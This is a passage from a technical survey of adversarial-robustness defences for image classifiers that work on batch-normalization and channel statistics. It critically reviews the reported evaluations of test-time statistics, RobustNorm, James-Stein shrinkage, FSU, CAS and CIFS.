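This is the most direct test of the defence, and it makes replay a likely explanation for much of the gain that Awais and colleagues found. Their attacks also seem to have been weak. At a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255), BIM left their undefended CIFAR-10 network with 23.1% accuracy, whereas AutoAttack left 8.8% at less than a third of that budget, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ. A better test of their explanation would classify attacked images with the statistics of a separate *clean* batch. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain could not come from matching the statistics to the attack.

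Replay is sometimes the stronger test, however. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined a version of dent that adapts to each image separately. With one adversarially trained network, the defended model kept 80.1% accuracy when AutoAttack was run on it directly, but only 58.4% on PGD examples made on the undefended network. The undefended network itself had 57.3% under AutoAttack. Dent changes the model after every step of the attack, so the attacker's gradients are always slightly out of date. Chen and colleagues also designed their replayed attacks to produce confident mistakes, which are harder to undo. A defence that adapts at test time therefore needs both kinds of test and should be judged by its lowest accuracy.

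*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) found similar problems in nine defences that run an iterative procedure on each input. All nine were less robust than their developers had reported, and four made an already robust network weaker. None of the nine works by replacing the batch statistics alone, a simpler defence that is easier to attack with ordinary gradients.

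*An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses* (Goel, 2020) reports a small test that leaves the same question open. On MNIST under FGSM with a budget of 0.1, a network that normalized with test-time statistics had 69% accuracy, compared with 23% for the baseline. Their clean accuracies were 97% and 98%, respectively. Goel doesn't say which network the FGSM gradients came from, so it may have been the baseline.

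The defended network also had batch normalization after every convolutional or dense layer, while the baseline had none, and the two were trained separately. Without a result for the defended network with running statistics, we can't tell how much the test-time statistics contributed. The MNIST network of Awais and colleagues kept 59.6% accuracy under FGSM with running statistics and twice Goel's perturbation budget, so the choice of network alone could matter a great deal. Goel considered 69% too low for practical use and didn't test this defence against PGD.

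### RobustNorm

Awais and colleagues also designed a new layer, RobustNorm, which divides by a power of the channel's range instead of its standard deviation:

$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu_c}{r_c^{\,p}},\qquad r_c=\max z-\min z$$

The maximum and minimum are taken over all values of the channel in the batch. Awais and colleagues set $p$ to 0.2 because training converged fastest at that value, although other values gave better robustness. Unlike replacing the running statistics, RobustNorm requires training a new network.

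Because the power is small, the divisor changes little when the scale of the values changes. The layer divides by $32^{0.2}=2$ if the range is 32, and by 4 if it is 1,024. An attack that makes all values 32 times larger therefore makes the output 16 times larger, whereas batch normalization would cancel the change. RobustNorm still completely cancels a shift common to all values, as long as it subtracts the batch mean.

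On CIFAR-10 under PGD, a ResNet-38 reached 72.3% accuracy with RobustNorm, versus 20.8% with batch normalization and running statistics. For VGG-16, the figures were 79.3% and 51.5%. On ImageNet, RobustNorm raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 under PGD from 4.4% to 20.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 62.9% to 61.6%.

A second version of RobustNorm uses the running mean, which makes it more suitable for small batches. It did about as well, with 72.5% for the ResNet-38 and 18.7% on ImageNet. This version doesn't subtract the batch mean, so most of the improvement must come from dividing by the range or from differences in what the network learned, rather than from cancelling a common shift.

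Awais and colleagues again give no details of how they computed the attacks. The ResNet-38 with RobustNorm kept only 29.2% accuracy under CW, far less than under PGD. This may be because CW doesn't have the same fixed budget, but PGD may also have failed to find adversarial examples that exist. AutoAttack, which includes an attack without gradients, would help distinguish between these explanations.

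### Statistics from a second network

In a later variant, the statistics come from a different network that sees the same image. Lo and Patel (2024), in *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images alongside a VGG-19 with fixed weights, which had learned to classify ImageNet. If $z_t$ are the features of the first network and $z_s$ those of the second, the layer computes

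$$\sigma(z_s)\,\frac{z_t-\mu(z_t)}{\sigma(z_t)}+\mu(z_s)$$

and then applies a scale and shift that also depend on $z_s$. It removes the mean and standard deviation of the attacked features and puts those of the second network in their place. Lo and Patel expect the second network's statistics to change less, because the attacker concentrates on the network that makes the prediction.

The attacks were computed through the whole system rather than replayed from existing adversarial examples. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, accuracy rose from 0% to 31.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.5%. An adversarially trained network reached 51.6% under attack and 83.3% on clean images, but its training needed about four times as much computation.

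However, the attack had only five steps. An attacker with more steps could also look for changes that disturb the second network, whose gradients are available too. The 31.5% is therefore an optimistic estimate, and it is still well below the result of adversarial training.

### James-Stein shrinkage

Ivolgina and colleagues keep the structure of batch normalization but change how it estimates the mean and variance. They build on a 1961 result by the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein, who showed that when three or more means are estimated at once from noisy data, moving all the estimates towards zero by a suitable factor lowers the expected total squared error, although it can make individual estimates worse. A network layer estimates a mean for every channel, so it could benefit from the same method.

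For $C$ channels with $n=BHW$ values each, the new mean is

$$\mu_c^{\mathrm{JS}}=\left(1-\frac{(C-2)\,s^2}{\sum_k\mu_k^2}\right)\mu_c$$

where $s^2$ is a variance that controls how strongly the means shrink. The new variance is

$$\sigma_c^{2,\mathrm{JS}}=\frac{n}{n+1}\,\sigma_c^2+aV,\qquad V=\Big(\prod_k\sigma_k^2\Big)^{1/C}$$

with $0\le a\le \frac{4n(C-1)}{(n+1)((n-1)C+2)}$. The formula adds a small multiple of $V$, the geometric mean of all the channel variances.

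The change in variance is tiny for realistic layers. With 32 images, 32-by-32 grids and 64 channels, $n$ is 32,768 and $a$ is at most 0.00012, so a channel's variance changes by about 0.01% if it equals $V$. Ivolgina and colleagues argue that dividing by a larger variance makes the layer less sensitive to attacks, but the effect on such a channel is negligible, and the formula lowers the variance of channels whose variance exceeds roughly $4V$.

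The effect on the mean depends on what $s^2$ stands for. In the original theory, it is the variance of the error in each estimated mean. Suppose the 64 channel means average zero and have a variance of 0.25, and the values within each channel are independent with variance 1. Then $s^2$ is 1/32,768, and the layer multiplies every mean by 0.9999. But Ivolgina and colleagues describe $s^2$ as the variance of the vector of means. If they mean the variance between channels, $s^2$ is 0.25 and the factor is 0.03. The layer would then subtract almost none of the mean, a large change to the network that the theory doesn't support.

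### The attack as random noise

The main theorem of Ivolgina and colleagues extends the James-Stein result to attacked data. They write the observed means as $Z=X+Y$, where $X$ follows a normal distribution around the true means $\theta$ and $Y$ is the effect of the attack. They assume that $Y$ is independent of $X$, has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian, meaning that large values are at least as rare as in some normal distribution. According to the theorem, the shrunken estimate of $\theta$ always has a lower expected squared error than $Z$ when there are three or more channels. They also give a similar theorem for variances.

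Both proofs mistakenly use the inequality that the average of reciprocals is at most the reciprocal of the average, when it is at least that large. For 1 and 3, the average of the reciprocals is 0.67 and the reciprocal of the average is 0.5.

The theorem about means is also false as stated. Suppose three channels have true means of 100, 0 and 0, and $X$ has variance 1 in each. An attack adds 2 or −2 to the first channel with equal probability, which satisfies all the assumptions. Shrinkage then raises the expected squared error by about 0.0007, which is small, but the theorem rules out any increase. A version that limits the size of the attack might still hold.

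Even a correct theorem would have little bearing on real attacks. Ivolgina and colleagues justify the sub-Gaussian assumption by the perturbation budget, since any bounded quantity is sub-Gaussian after subtracting its mean. But a budget doesn't make the perturbation independent of the image or give it a mean of zero. FGSM, for example, uses the image and its label to compute the direction of every change.

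In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, with 3,072 weights of equal size, an attack changes the sum about $\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx 55$ times as much as independent random changes of the same size typically do. Treating the attack as independent noise leaves out the coordination that makes it effective. Assuming a zero average also fits poorly with the ResNet-20 measurements, in which channels tended to deviate in the same direction from batch to batch.

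The theorem also has a different aim from the defence of Awais and colleagues, since it concerns how accurately the layer can estimate the *clean* mean from attacked data. In the earlier example, a perfect estimate would be 2, and subtracting it would leave the whole shift of 0.5 in the features. Batch statistics cancel a shift common to the whole batch because they include that shift.

Some of the experiments don't fit the theory either. In one set, Ivolgina and colleagues added random noise instead of running an attack. At the lowest noise level, with batches of 32 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 60.7% with their layer and 29.8% with standard batch normalization. But the density they give for the noise is that of a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance, so it is not sub-Gaussian.

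They also tested a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 under FGSM and PGD. The table gives percentage accuracy at a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255, for three batch sizes. The "earlier version" is a 2024 layer by Khoshsirat and Kambhamettu that also applies the formula for the mean to the variance.

| Layer | FGSM, 32 | FGSM, 64 | FGSM, 128 | PGD, 32 | PGD, 64 | PGD, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard batch normalization | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
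| Shrunken mean only | 34.4 | 26.8 | 16.6 | 19.6 | 13.7 | 5.3 |
| Earlier version | 37.0 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 28.4 | 28.6 | 25.5 |
| Shrunken mean and new variance | 42.7 | 43.3 | 36.4 | 27.5 | 32.1 | 24.5 |

The gains under attack came with almost no loss of clean accuracy, which was about 80% with both the standard layer and the full method. Shrinking only the mean helped most with small batches, where estimates are noisiest. The full method did best with batches of 64, the only size at which it beat the earlier version under PGD.

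Adding the new variance formula raises the results for the mean alone by 8 to 20 points, which is hard to explain when the formula changes a typical variance by only about 0.01%. The networks may differ in other ways, since Ivolgina and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, or the code may not match the formulas.

The PGD attack was also weak, because its five steps of 1/255 could move a pixel value by at most 5/255 (about 0.02), less than the budget of 0.03. Yet accuracy with the full method and batches of 32 fell from 27.5% at that budget to 6.8% at a budget of 0.3. The larger budget couldn't have let the steps move pixels any further, so the drop probably comes from a random starting point, which adds more noise as the budget grows.

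Ivolgina and colleagues attacked the trained networks, but they don't specify whether the gradients passed through the shrinkage formulas. They also don't specify whether the layers used batch or running statistics at test time. If the layers used running statistics, the batch size affected only training, and the results are not a test of normalizing with the test batch.

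## Adding random noise to channel means and standard deviations

Feature Statistics with Uncertainty (FSU) randomly shifts and rescales every channel of every image instead of trying to estimate better channel statistics. The changes tend to be larger in channels whose statistics vary more across the batch. Wang and colleagues designed FSU after finding that attacks reduced this variation in an adversarially trained network. They report very large gains under some attacks and almost none under AutoAttack.

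### Origin in domain generalization

The formulas come from research on a different problem, domain generalization, in which a network has to classify images in a style that was absent from its training data, such as sketches after training on photographs and paintings. Per-image channel means and standard deviations carry much of the information about style, including colour, texture and contrast, so a network trained on only a narrow range of these statistics may fail when they change.

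*Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2022) introduces DSU (Domain Shifts with Uncertainty), a method that artificially widens the range of channel statistics in training. It replaces each channel's mean and standard deviation with random values near the original ones. The network must still give the same label, so it learns to rely less on the exact statistics.

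Two earlier methods, MixStyle and pAdaIN, also changed these statistics, but took the new values from other images. MixStyle blends the statistics of two images, and pAdaIN swaps them. If two images have means of 0.2 and 0.8 in a channel, a blend always lies between the two. DSU can also produce means below 0.2 or above 0.8, and it can move each channel in a different direction.

Li and colleagues tested DSU on PACS, a dataset of images in four styles. They trained a ResNet-18 on three styles and tested it on the fourth. The table gives percentage accuracy for each held-out style.

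| Held-out style | Ordinary training | MixStyle | DSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 74.3 | 82.3 | 83.6 |
| Cartoon | 76.7 | 79.0 | 79.6 |
| Photo | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
| Sketch | 68.7 | 73.8 | 77.6 |
| Average | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.1 |

DSU helped most with paintings and sketches, although MixStyle achieved much of the same gain. Accuracy on photographs fell slightly, perhaps because the network had already learned from ImageNet photographs and the noise weakened that advantage. For a network that labels every pixel of a street scene and was trained on images from a computer game, DSU raised the average overlap with the correct regions in real photographs from 37.0% to 43.1%.

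DSU adds noise only during training. Li and colleagues remove the module at test time, so the network always gives the same answer for the same image. FSU can also stay active at test time, so its results may reflect both what the network learned and the effect of noise during testing.

### Resampling one channel

FSU uses the same formulas as DSU. It starts with the per-image means $\mu_{b,c}$ and standard deviations $\sigma_{b,c}$ of a batch of $B$ images, and computes how much each of them varies across the batch:

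$$S_{\mu,c}=\sqrt{\frac1B\sum_b\big(\mu_{b,c}-\bar\mu_c\big)^2},\qquad S_{\sigma,c}=\sqrt{\frac1B\sum_b\big(\sigma_{b,c}-\bar\sigma_c\big)^2}$$

Here $\bar\mu_c$ and $\bar\sigma_c$ are the averages over the batch. For every image and channel, FSU then draws two random numbers, $u_{b,c}$ and $v_{b,c}$, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They give the new statistics:

$$\mu'_{b,c}=\mu_{b,c}+u_{b,c}\,S_{\mu,c},\qquad \sigma'_{b,c}=\sigma_{b,c}+v_{b,c}\,S_{\sigma,c}$$

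Finally, it removes the old statistics from each value $z$ in the channel and puts in the new ones:

$$z'=\sigma'_{b,c}\,\frac{z-\mu_{b,c}}{\sigma_{b,c}}+\mu'_{b,c}$$

Suppose four images have means of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in one channel. Their average is 0.5, and their spread is $\sqrt{(0.09+0.01+0.01+0.09)/4}\approx 0.224$. A random draw of $+1$ for the first image would move its mean from 0.2 to 0.424, and a draw of $-1$ would move it to $-0.024$.

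Suppose also that the first image has a standard deviation of 0.1, that the standard deviations have a spread of 0.02, and that the second draw is $-1$. The new standard deviation is $0.1-0.02=0.08$. A position with the value 0.3 was one standard deviation above the old mean, so its new value is one new standard deviation above the new mean, or $0.424+0.08=0.504$.

FSU changes the overall level and contrast of a channel but not the pattern within it, so the strongest responses stay where they were as long as the new standard deviation is positive. If an attack makes a filter respond at the wrong place in the image, that error passes through the module, although later layers may respond to it differently.

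FSU has no weights to learn and takes little extra time. Each random draw enters the formula as a separate number, so gradients can pass through the rest of the calculation. Wang and colleagues can therefore use FSU when training or fine-tuning a network, computing an attack, and making predictions. The noise depends on the other images in the batch and is zero when the batch contains only one image.

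### Gains under PGD and CW

FSU raised the accuracy of a normally trained CIFAR-10 model under ten-step PGD from 5.3% to 69.0%. Wang and colleagues used test batches of 1,000 images, which give a precise estimate of the spread. FSU also raised the accuracy of adversarially trained models under the CW attack from less than 1% to between 64% and 84%.

The first result is surprisingly good for a model without adversarial training, but ten-step PGD is a much weaker test than AutoAttack, especially for a classifier with random components.

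The CW figures are also hard to compare with ordinary robust accuracy, because CW has no fixed perturbation budget. Given enough steps, it can usually find some change that fools a deterministic network, so accuracy below 1% doesn't mean the original models were useless against small perturbations. The 64% to 84% figures don't measure how many images resist every change within a given budget.

### Noise around the wrong value

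Wang and colleagues argue that resampling helps reconstruct attacked examples and "calibrate the shifted distributions". To do this, the noise would have to move the statistics back towards their clean values. However, FSU centres the noise on the attacked image's statistics, because the clean ones are unavailable. Positive and negative draws are equally likely, so the average correction is zero.

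Suppose an attack raises the mean of the first image from 0.2 to 0.35, while the spread stays at 0.224. FSU then draws new means that average 0.35. A draw brings the mean closer to 0.2 only if it lands between 0.05 and 0.35, which happens about 41% of the time. The expected squared error more than triples, from $0.15^2=0.0225$ to $0.0225+0.05=0.0725$.

FSU does widen the distribution of means across the batch. For independent draws, the expected variance after resampling is

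$$S_\mu^2+\Big(1-\frac1B\Big)S_\mu^2$$

With 1,000 images, this is almost exactly twice the original variance. Wang and colleagues prove this doubling. It could cancel the narrowing they measured under attack only if the attack had halved the variance. A smaller reduction would leave the attacked batch with more variance than a clean batch has without FSU.

The doubling also applies to clean images. If the variance of the means is 0.05 in a clean batch and 0.04 in an attacked one, FSU raises them to about 0.10 and 0.08 in large batches. The attacked batch still has 20% less variance than the clean one, and the absolute difference doubles.

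A wider spread also doesn't restore the differences between images that an attack has removed. Suppose an attack pulls the means 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 together to 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65. Doubling each mean's distance from the average would restore all four values. FSU instead adds independent noise to each mean, so two neighbouring images, whose means now differ by 0.1, would swap order about 26% of the time.

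A researcher could test this explanation directly by comparing FSU with a version that stretches the means away from their average without adding noise. If the gains come from correcting the spread, the noiseless version should work at least as well. If only the noisy version works, the gains must come from something else, such as noise interfering with the attack.

### Why noise can undo a minimal attack

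The CW results have a simpler explanation, which also applies to noise that has nothing to do with channel statistics. CW looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and its penalty for failing to fool the network is

$$\max\big(Z_y-\max_{i\ne y}Z_i,\;-k\big)$$

where $Z_y$ is the network's score for the correct label, $Z_i$ is its score for another label, and $k$ is a setting called the confidence. A high $k$ rewards the attack for making the wrong label win by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues set $k$ to 0, so the attack gains nothing from going further once the wrong label is ahead. The resulting image typically lies just across the decision boundary, where a small disturbance can push it back.

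*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) measured this effect with several ways of disturbing an image. PGD and CW were used to find adversarial examples with the smallest possible changes, which reduced accuracy to 0%. Disturbing these images before classification restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet at the best setting, compared with 93.6% and 76.1% on clean, undisturbed images.

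Gaussian and uniform noise worked about as well as reducing the number of colours or compressing the image. The size of the disturbance mattered, not its type. It had to be large enough to overwhelm the attack but small enough for the network to recognize the picture. Colour reduction and compression involve no randomness, and none of the four methods estimates or corrects channel statistics, so a large recovery under CW is weak evidence that FSU works by calibrating the features.

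To explain why adversarial examples are less stable than ordinary images, Dziedzic and Krishnan approximate how the network's confidence $f$ in a class changes when noise $\eta$ is added to an image:

$$f(x+\eta)\approx f(x)+\eta^\top\nabla f(x)+\tfrac12\,\eta^\top H(x)\,\eta$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ shows how quickly the confidence changes around the image, and the Hessian matrix $H$ shows how quickly the gradient changes. Noise has little effect when both are small, but if either is large, a small disturbance in the wrong direction can change the label.

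For natural images, the class with the highest confidence always had the smallest gradient, so noise tended not to change the prediction. Adversarial examples deviated from this pattern more often when the attack had made a smaller change. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure the strongest curvature, were also about ten times higher on average for adversarial examples than for the originals. USAD, the batch detector from the section on two-sample tests, uses the same instability to detect adversarial examples.

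### More than half of the labels recovered

Closeness to the boundary doesn't explain the whole gain. Suppose the correct label's score is 0.01 below the wrong one's after an attack, and noise adds a random amount to the difference, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The correct label then scores higher about 49% of the time. Near a flat boundary, symmetric noise can return at most half of the images to the correct side, but the models with FSU classified 64% to 84% correctly.

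One possible reason is that the boundary curves. An attack may have pushed the image into a narrow region of the wrong class with the correct class on several sides, so most random moves lead out of it. In the formula above, the gradient term averages to zero under symmetric noise, but the curvature term need not. If the noise has variance $s^2$ in every direction, the curvature term changes the confidence by an average of $\frac12 s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The high eigenvalues that Dziedzic and Krishnan found fit this explanation, although they measured only the largest curvature, not the sum.

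The other possible reason applies if the noise is active while CW runs. The attack tests its image repeatedly, each time with new random draws, and normally keeps the smallest change that has caused an error. An image that fools the network on only 10% of draws has a 99.5% chance of doing so at least once in 50 tests. The attack may then record it as a success and stop looking for larger changes, even though the network still has a 90% chance of classifying the image correctly on the next draw.

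Dziedzic and Krishnan saw this problem with another randomized defence, RobustNet, which adds noise before every convolutional layer. They tested it with the Boundary attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that the network misclassifies and gradually moves it towards the original. Only about 20% of the starting images still fooled the network when the main part of the attack began. Such an attack can fail because it relies on an image that was misclassified only under a particular draw of the noise, even if a reliable adversarial example exists nearby.

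### Attacks that go further

An attacker can counter noise by making a larger change to the image. If the correct label trails by 1 instead of 0.01 in the example above, the same noise restores it only 2.3% of the time. Dziedzic and Krishnan call this closing the "recovery window", because the defender would need so much noise to undo the attack that the network could no longer recognize the image. The changes that closed the window were still too small for people to notice.

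The attacker doesn't need to know which kind of noise the defender uses. Dziedzic and Krishnan made CIFAR-10 images that could fool a network despite Laplace noise, which produces occasional large values. On the same images, accuracy fell to 23.8% for a network with Gaussian noise and 3.05% for one that compressed images in the frequency domain. These attacks used a single adaptive step, and accuracy fell to zero when the attacker could take as many steps as needed.

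Those experiments added noise to the image, whereas FSU adds it inside the network. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that adding noise throughout a network made it more robust than adding it only at the input or only in the inner layers. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the best arrangement used noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 at the first layer and 0.1 before all the others. Increasing the noise at the first layer to 0.3 did not make up for leaving it out elsewhere.

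The network also has to be trained with the noise. In a related experiment, Dziedzic and Krishnan added noise to the weights instead of the features. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 had little effect on clean accuracy but gave no robustness. At 0.02, the accuracy of a network trained without noise fell to chance. Networks trained with noise tolerated 0.07 and became more robust, though they lost some clean accuracy.

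Part of the improvement from FSU could therefore be real, especially if the network has trained with it. FSU also disturbs a channel more strongly than adding independent noise of the same size at each position. On an 8-by-8 grid, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.224 changes the channel mean by only about 0.028, because the 64 values largely cancel. FSU moves all positions together, so the mean changes by the full 0.224.

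This strong noise makes the results of ordinary PGD harder to interpret. If FSU is active, new random draws change the gradient at every step. One step may partly undo the previous one, so the attack makes less progress within its ten steps even if the image has an adversarial example nearby. An attacker can reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over many draws, but the March 2025 version of the FSU paper reports no such attack.

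Papernot and coauthors found in 2022 that most defences that randomly transform the input don't have enough randomness to withstand even standard PGD. FSU withstood it in the test with the normally trained model. Its noise is as large as the natural variation between images, so an attack may have to account for the randomness. For RobustNet, Dziedzic and Krishnan found that averaging over ten draws lowered accuracy by about 10% compared with standard PGD, and that further draws lowered it little more. RobustNet therefore kept some of its apparent robustness, but how much averaging would lower FSU's accuracy is unknown.

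Comparisons with adversarial training also depend on the attack. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using versions of CW and PGD that accounted for the randomness. RobustNet did better than adversarial training under CW but worse under PGD. Combining the two methods improved on adversarial training alone under both attacks. These results give some reason to add FSU to adversarially trained networks, as Wang and colleagues do, but also a reason not to judge FSU mainly by how it does under CW.

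### Fine-tuning and AutoAttack

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned adversarially trained models with FSU, but this barely improved accuracy under AutoAttack. The largest gain was from 46.82% to 47.10%, and some settings lowered accuracy. That gain amounts to 28 images on a test set of 10,000, the size of CIFAR-10's. They ran each experiment once, so a difference this small could come from chance in the fine-tuning or in the random draws.

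AutoAttack is a better test than CW with zero confidence because it searches within a fixed perturbation budget, and two of its attacks keep increasing the loss after the label has changed. The adversarial examples from those two attacks can lie well beyond the decision boundary, where noise is less likely to restore the correct label. If FSU was active during the evaluation, its noise may also have inflated the score, which would make the gain of only 0.28 points even weaker evidence of added robustness.

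Wang and colleagues report much better results in the abstract of their June 2025 revision, with improvements of up to 17.13% under AutoAttack and 34.82% under CW from fine-tuning existing models with FSU. The abstract doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains. A model that starts at 46.82% would reach 63.95% with a gain of 17.13 points, or 54.84% with a relative gain of 17.13%. Both are far above the 47.10% in the March version, so the models, the fine-tuning or the evaluation must have changed.

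The revision also describes the effect of attacks more cautiously. The March abstract stated that attacks "will shift" the distributions of feature statistics and presented this as a theoretical discovery, but by June the wording was "tend to shift", with both theory and experiments cited in support. The June abstract still attributes the improvement to calibrating the shifted distributions. No independent group appears to have tested this explanation or the new results.

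## Reweighting channels and switching between sets of statistics

A defence can also act on channel statistics without adding noise to them. Some networks multiply each channel by a weight so that channels an attacker can exploit have less influence. Others store several sets of normalization statistics and choose or blend them according to whether the input looks attacked. Nearly all of these networks also undergo adversarial training, so testing the benefit of reweighting or switching requires a comparison with adversarial training alone.

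### Channel-wise activation suppressing

Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, compared the per-image channel means of clean and PGD-attacked CIFAR-10 images just before the final layer. In networks with ordinary training, attacked images had higher means and activated the 512 channels of a ResNet-18 more evenly. Bai and colleagues counted a channel as active if its mean exceeded 1% of the largest channel mean. Attacked images often activated channels that clean images of the same class rarely activated, and they activated the usual channels less. Adversarial training made the means of clean and attacked images more similar, but attacked images still activated about 150 rarely used channels.

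Channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) tries to silence these channels. It adds a small auxiliary classifier, a single linear layer, inside the network. The classifier takes the image's channel means $\mu_c$ and computes a score for each class $k$:

$$s_k=\sum_c M_{c,k}\,\mu_c$$

The learned weight $M_{c,k}$ expresses how much channel $c$ counts towards class $k$. CAS then multiplies every value in channel $c$ by the weight for the class with the highest score, $\hat y$:

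$$\tilde z_c=M_{c,\hat y}\,z_c$$

During training it uses the weights for the true label instead. The network and the auxiliary classifiers learn together from attacked images, with the loss

$$L=L_{\text{final}}+\frac{\beta}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}L_{\text{aux},s}$$

where $S$ is the number of auxiliary classifiers and $\beta$ sets their importance. Each term is the usual classification loss. The weights depend only on per-image statistics, so CAS works on one image at a time.

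Suppose a layer has three channels with means of 2, 1 and 1 for a picture of a cat. The auxiliary classifier's weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for "cat" and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 for "dog". The scores are 2.7 for cat and 1.8 for dog, so CAS multiplies the channels by the cat weights. If an attack raises the third mean to 2, cat still wins by 2.8 to 2.7, and CAS shrinks the third channel to 0.2, which removes most of the attack's effect. But if the attack raises the third mean to 2.2, dog wins by 2.88 to 2.82. The auxiliary classifier is now wrong, so CAS helps the attacker by keeping the third channel at 1.98 and shrinking the first, which identified the cat, to 0.2.

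The table shows percentage accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the end of training, first without CAS and then with it. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training, and "CW" is PGD with the CW loss. The budget is 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.3 → 86.8 | 46.5 → 48.9 | 49.0 → 53.3 | 41.9 → 44.7 |
| TRADES | 83.5 → 85.8 | 52.8 → 56.0 | 50.9 → 67.2 | 47.5 → 48.4 |
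| MART | 82.2 → 87.0 | 52.7 → 54.4 | 49.4 → 63.2 | 45.5 → 46.4 |

The large gains under CW mostly disappear under AutoAttack. With TRADES, CAS adds 16 points under CW but 1 point under AutoAttack. The gain is even larger under NAttack, an attack that only queries the network. With ordinary adversarial training, CAS raised accuracy under NAttack from 45.1% to 83.3%, but the same kind of network had 44.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues explain that CAS widens the gap between the scores of different classes, which makes attacks based on that gap less effective. This is a reason to distrust those attacks here, since the AutoAttack results show that the adversarial examples still exist.

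Both the multiplication and the position of CAS in the network affect robustness. When Bai and colleagues kept the auxiliary classifier but left out the reweighting, accuracy under PGD fell to 44.2%, below that of plain adversarial training. CAS worked best in the last of the four blocks. In the second block, it reduced accuracy under PGD to 40.3%, probably because early channels carry little information about the class.

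### Weights from several likely classes

*CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined which channels attacks activate, not only how many. The final layer's weights show whether a channel raises or lowers the score of the correct class. In a network with ordinary training, attacks amplified the channels that lower that score. Adversarial training reduced this effect, but many of these channels remained too active.

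Their method, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS), also uses an auxiliary classifier, which they call a probe. For each channel, it asks how the probe's scores would change if every value in the channel rose by a small amount $\delta_c$, which raises the per-image channel mean by the same amount. The relevance of the channel is

$$g_c=\frac{\partial}{\partial\delta_c}\sum_{k\in\text{top 2}}s_k$$

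where the sum covers the two classes with the highest scores. A softmax function turns the relevances into positive weights:

$$m_c=\frac{e^{g_c}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}$$

For example, relevances of 2, 0 and −1 give weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. CAS has no such rule to keep its weights positive, so a negative weight can flip the sign of a channel's activations instead of suppressing them. The training loss for CIFS has the same two parts as the CAS loss, rescaled so that their weights add to 1.

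Using two classes gives the network a chance to recover from a mistake by the probe. Under PGD, the correct class was an adversarially trained ResNet-18's top prediction for 46.6% of images and among its top two for 71.7%. When Yan and colleagues built CIFS with only the top class, an attack that fooled the probe always fooled the whole network. With two classes, an attack aimed at the probes reduced their accuracy to 48.7%, but the final output was 55.0% accurate. Adding a third class made the network slightly less robust, perhaps because the extra class brings in irrelevant channels.

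### Attacks on the auxiliary classifiers

Bai and colleagues tested attacks on their module, using the combined loss for the attacks in their main table. They also attacked the auxiliary classifier alone, and the adversarially trained network had 48.0% accuracy under PGD in that test. Yan and colleagues made the test harder by letting the attacker choose how much weight to give each classifier. They placed the modules in the last two blocks of a ResNet-18 and reported the lowest accuracy over all choices of weight.

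| Attack on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No module | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 on the final output | 46.6 | 88.5 | 52.6 |
| PGD-20 on the combined loss, $\beta=2$ | – | 49.8 | 51.2 |
| PGD-20 on the first auxiliary classifier | – | 45.3 | 55.0 |
| PGD-20 on the second auxiliary classifier | – | 87.9 | 52.3 |
| PGD-100, worst case | 44.7 | 43.2 | 48.7 |
| Reduced AutoAttack | 44.0 | 42.7 | 46.2 |

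The CAS network was correct on 88.5% of images when the attack used only the final loss, compared with 86.7% of clean images. Since the attack raised accuracy, its gradients were clearly useless. The likely cause is that CAS chooses one class's weights, as in the cat example. A small change to the image leaves that choice the same, so the gradient of the final loss does not reflect how much damage switching to another class's weights would do. When the attack targeted the first auxiliary classifier instead, the network did worse with CAS than without it.

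The two groups also disagree about whether CAS helps against AutoAttack, though both found a small effect. Adversarial training with CAS gained 2.8 points in Bai and colleagues' tests and lost 1.3 in Yan and colleagues' tests. The tests differed in several ways. Yan and colleagues used 2,000 images and ran only Square Attack and one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, while Bai and colleagues got their best results with a single module in the last block.

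CIFS kept a gain of 4 points under the worst PGD attack, but most of it depends on when training stops. Adversarially trained networks often lose robustness late in training as they overfit. At its best point in training, the ResNet-18 had 49.5% accuracy under PGD-100 without CIFS and 49.8% with it. The best results for a larger network, WideResNet-28, were 54.2% without CIFS and 52.0% with it. CIFS therefore seems to help mainly by preventing overfitting, which stopping training early does with less computation, and not by raising the robustness a network can reach. Adding CIFS to TRADES reduced accuracy under PGD-100 from 48.8% to 43.7%.

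Both methods use one weight for a whole channel, even if the attack affects only part of it. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) proposes scaling each value separately.

### Separate normalization for clean and attacked images

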